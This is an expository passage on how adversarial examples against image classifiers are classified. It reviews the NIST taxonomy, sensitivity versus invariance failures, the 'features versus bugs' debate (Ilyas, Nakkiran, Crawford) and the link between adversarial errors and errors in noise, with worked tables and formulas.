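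Vassilev and colleagues do not divide attacks into exclusive kinds. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model reads, appears under four different headings because it can serve four different aims. The split between the two evasion entries rests on the attacker's knowledge, so two attackers could produce the identical image file and fall under different entries. (A notice that accompanies *Adversarial Machine Learning* reports an error on the index's first page, so details of the list may change.)

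This scheme makes sense for a security manual because an engineer needs to know who might attack and what access they have, and can restrict that access without a theory of why the model fails. But the scheme doesn't establish whether two evasion attacks need the same repair to the model.

### Several shortcomings under one name

Jacobsen and colleagues want to classify the model's failures instead. They argue that "adversarial example" has become a single name for several limitations, some perhaps still undiscovered, and they call for precise definitions to separate them. Their own contribution is to distinguish a model that reacts to changes it should ignore from one that ignores changes it should react to.

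A linear model shows why repairing excessive sensitivity need not repair blindness, or vice versa. Suppose a score equals 10a + 0b, where a and b are two properties of the picture that both matter to its true label. The model is too sensitive to a and blind to b. Reducing the 10 to 1 makes the score a tenth as sensitive to a, but the model remains just as blind to b. In the general case, a matrix replaces the two weights. Its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any change, determines sensitivity and can vary independently of its smallest singular value and the directions it maps to zero, which determine blindness.

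The division between sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples has good evidence for being a natural one. The two failures have opposite causes, since in the first a model reacts to changes that leave the true label intact, and in the second it ignores changes that alter the label. On MNIST, training models to resist the first made them more vulnerable to the second. The boundary between the classes also doesn't depend on a perturbation budget, because an altered image either keeps its true label or does not. However, people must decide what the true label is, and they disagree about some images.

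### Features that people overlook

Oversensitivity may itself have several causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed one that could account for a large share of norm-bounded attacks. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. An ordinary classifier learns any pattern that predicts well, so an attacker can fool it by adding the faint pattern of another class.

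They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label until an attacker changes the input. Someone has to choose Δ, the set of changes the attacker may make.

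Suppose feature A averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of A gives the right answer 84% of the time and the sign of B 98%, so ordinary training should favor B. The table adds two attackers. One can move a feature by up to 0.2, and the other by up to 1.5 of that feature's standard deviations.

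| Feature | No attack | Change of 0.2 | Change of 1.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 79% | 31% |
| B | 98% | 2% | 69% |

Feature B is fragile under the first attacker, and feature A is fragile under the second. Both features exist in the data, but which one counts as non-robust depends on how people measure the attack. Ilyas and colleagues proved a more general version for data drawn from two normal distributions, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's L2 distance and the distance that suits the data. They call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because people choose the notion of similarity.

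### Learning from wrong labels

The main experiment tested whether the changes that attackers make contain real information about the classes:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a cat, and choose another class as the target.
2. Change the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigns it to the target class.
3. Label the result with the target class. To a person it is a cat with the wrong label.
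4. Do this for every training photograph, train a new network on the results, and test it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

The target class was random in one version and set by a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every cat "deer".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
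| Attacked, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong class, so a network that learned from the visible content would score below 10%. A network that scores above 10% can only have learned to recognize deer from the faint changes that made an earlier network classify pictures of cats as deer.

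In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove such patterns. For each training photograph, they altered another randomly chosen picture until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the photograph. The altered pictures should contain mainly the features that this network uses. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way, without attacks, showed considerable resistance to small changes.

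These results also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data pick up similar patterns. Among five network designs, the original attack most often fooled those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

### Bugs as well as features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found another explanation for part of the random-target result. An attack can also add faint traces of robust features, such as antlers. He attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to such traces. They cannot explain the fixed-rule result, because the robust features in each picture still strongly indicate the original class.

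The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for changes that fool one network and no other, by minimizing

L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps ten other networks fᵢ on the right one. He then trained new networks on the resulting pictures, labelling each as the class after its true one. The figures are for L∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

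| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Trained on the results: true labels | Trained on the results: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on his images learned only to match the visible content to its wrong labels, so these attacks exploit quirks of a single trained network. Attacks that exploit quirks and attacks that exploit features can lie in the same L∞ ball around the same photograph. He also found both kinds with L2 changes, so grouping attacks by norm does not separate them.

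Nakkiran also built a classification problem with no fragile features to exploit. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels was fooled by changes of 0.01, although it was robust after one pass through the data.

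The reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), accepts that both kinds exist. It argues that fixing bugs would still leave the problem of fragile features, and that Nakkiran's images fit the theory because a network also learns nothing from training on changes that fool no other network. The original paper's title had suggested a stronger claim, but a footnote in the paper already allowed for other causes.

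Researchers still dispute how real the features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures that contain only fragile features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels. They compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods kept 31% of its usual accuracy with fragile features and 79% with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts peculiar to labelled training. They extracted the fragile features from networks trained with labels, which may have favoured that result, but they extracted the robust features in the same way, and those still worked in training without labels.

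The line between what people and machines can see is also less sharp than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people picked from a list the label they thought a computer had given each adversarial image. They did better than chance on most images. Predicting a machine's mistake is easier than making the same mistake oneself, so the result shows at most that people and machines share some sensitivity.

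### Telling bugs from features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measure the distinction. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compare the copies' average output before and after the attack. A score of 1 means the two outputs differ as much as those for two ordinary pictures, one from each class. A score near 0 means they barely differ, and Crawford and colleagues call such an image a bug.

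The two kinds of attacked image also respond differently to random flipping, cropping, rotation and recolouring. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Images designed to fool only one network kept it 4% of the time, and 86% went back to the right label.

They also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that makes a network's loss less sensitive to small changes in its weights. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a score below 0.10.

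| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

SAM removed more than half of the bugs at the two smaller budgets but left the features as fragile as before. The average L2 change needed to alter the features was 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. That SAM reduced one weakness but not the other is good evidence that they have different causes. SAM was a weak defence, raising accuracy at 3/255 only from 3.7% to 7.5%.

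The shared-cure test would have put bugs and fragile features in one class instead of separate classes if it had considered only adversarial training, which protects against both.

The mix of bugs and features also depends on the budget. On an ordinary network, an attack at 3/255 finds many bugs and an attack at 8/255 finds almost none, so the conventional budget affects which weakness a benchmark measures. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran produced them nearly every time, but PGD finds features first when the budget is large enough to change them.

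There is no sharp boundary between bugs and features. Lowering the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 14.3%, and Crawford and colleagues expect that bugs and features lie on a continuous spectrum. They also warn that the measurement may fail for designs whose copies differ greatly.

Their repeat of the second Ilyas experiment weakens it considerably. A network trained on the "robust" pictures had 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%. Most of the attacks that succeeded at 8/255 exploited features, so the network had apparently learned fragile features again, even though the pictures were meant to exclude them.

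### Ordinary mistakes in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a failure that involves no attacker. Classifiers make mistakes when random noise covers a picture. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the rate of those mistakes determines how far away the nearest error is:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

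Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the function from the smoothing certificates. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of about 0.23. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5, which is 24 times that distance. Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary, but an attacker can put the whole change into that direction.

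The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate and the nearest error that PGD could reach. Most images lay close to the predicted line on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. Adversarial errors are therefore about as close as one would expect from the error rate in noise, and they need no special explanation.

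For noisy images, there is a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, where μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem does not cover the clean picture, for which the only evidence is the measurements.

Training results fit the idea that errors in noise and vulnerability to attacks are related. Adversarial training made networks more accurate in noise, and training on noise moderately improved resistance to attacks. Several published defences that only hid the network's gradients did not improve accuracy in noise either.

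Ford's grouping covers small pixel changes and noise on photographs, but it leaves out some of the most common accidental changes, such as fog and shifts in contrast. Training on noise raised an ImageNet network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered its accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy under a severe change of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Mądry's network resists small attacks but is no more accurate in noise, probably because its threshold filters make it highly nonlinear.

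Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, on pictures that people also found hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, which is evidence against treating the two as one kind. But when the attacker could use only pictures that the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled test errors. Training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect, as Ford and colleagues would predict.

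### One rotated photograph

Suppose a network trained against L∞ changes of 8/255 labels a photograph of a dog correctly, and no known attack within that limit changes the label. Someone then rotates the photograph by 20 degrees, and the network labels it a cat. Engstrom's grid search showed that such pictures are easy to find.

If norms define the classes, rotating an image is a new class of attack, because the rotated image lies far outside the standard norm balls. Researchers who classify attacks by norm would call it a "spatial attack" and give it a separate leaderboard.

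If classes are defined by what the attacker can do, the photograph fits existing ones. For Gilmer and colleagues, it is a content-preserving perturbation, like the pirate's cropped video of a boxing match. Under NIST's taxonomy, it is evasion, and black-box evasion if the attacker tried different angles and saw only the model's outputs.

If attacks are classed by the features they exploit, nobody can yet say which class the rotation belongs to. The published accuracies are compatible with three explanations. The rotation may expose a quirk of this one network. Errors often come and go as the angle changes, and those that vanish after a small further turn resemble Crawford's bugs. The rotation may instead expose a useful feature that many networks share, such as the outline of an upright dog. Or the network may have seen too few tilted dogs, which would fit the large gains from training on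 rotated pictures.

Any answer would depend partly on which perturbations researchers choose to include in Δ. The upright outline is a robust feature if Δ contains only faint pixel noise, but fragile if Δ includes rotations. Tramèr and Boneh built their conflict theorem on the same observation.

A crooked camera could produce exactly the same image file as an attacker, and the network would make the same mistake for the same reason. But under the definitions of Gilmer and colleagues and of NIST, the camera's image would not be an adversarial example.
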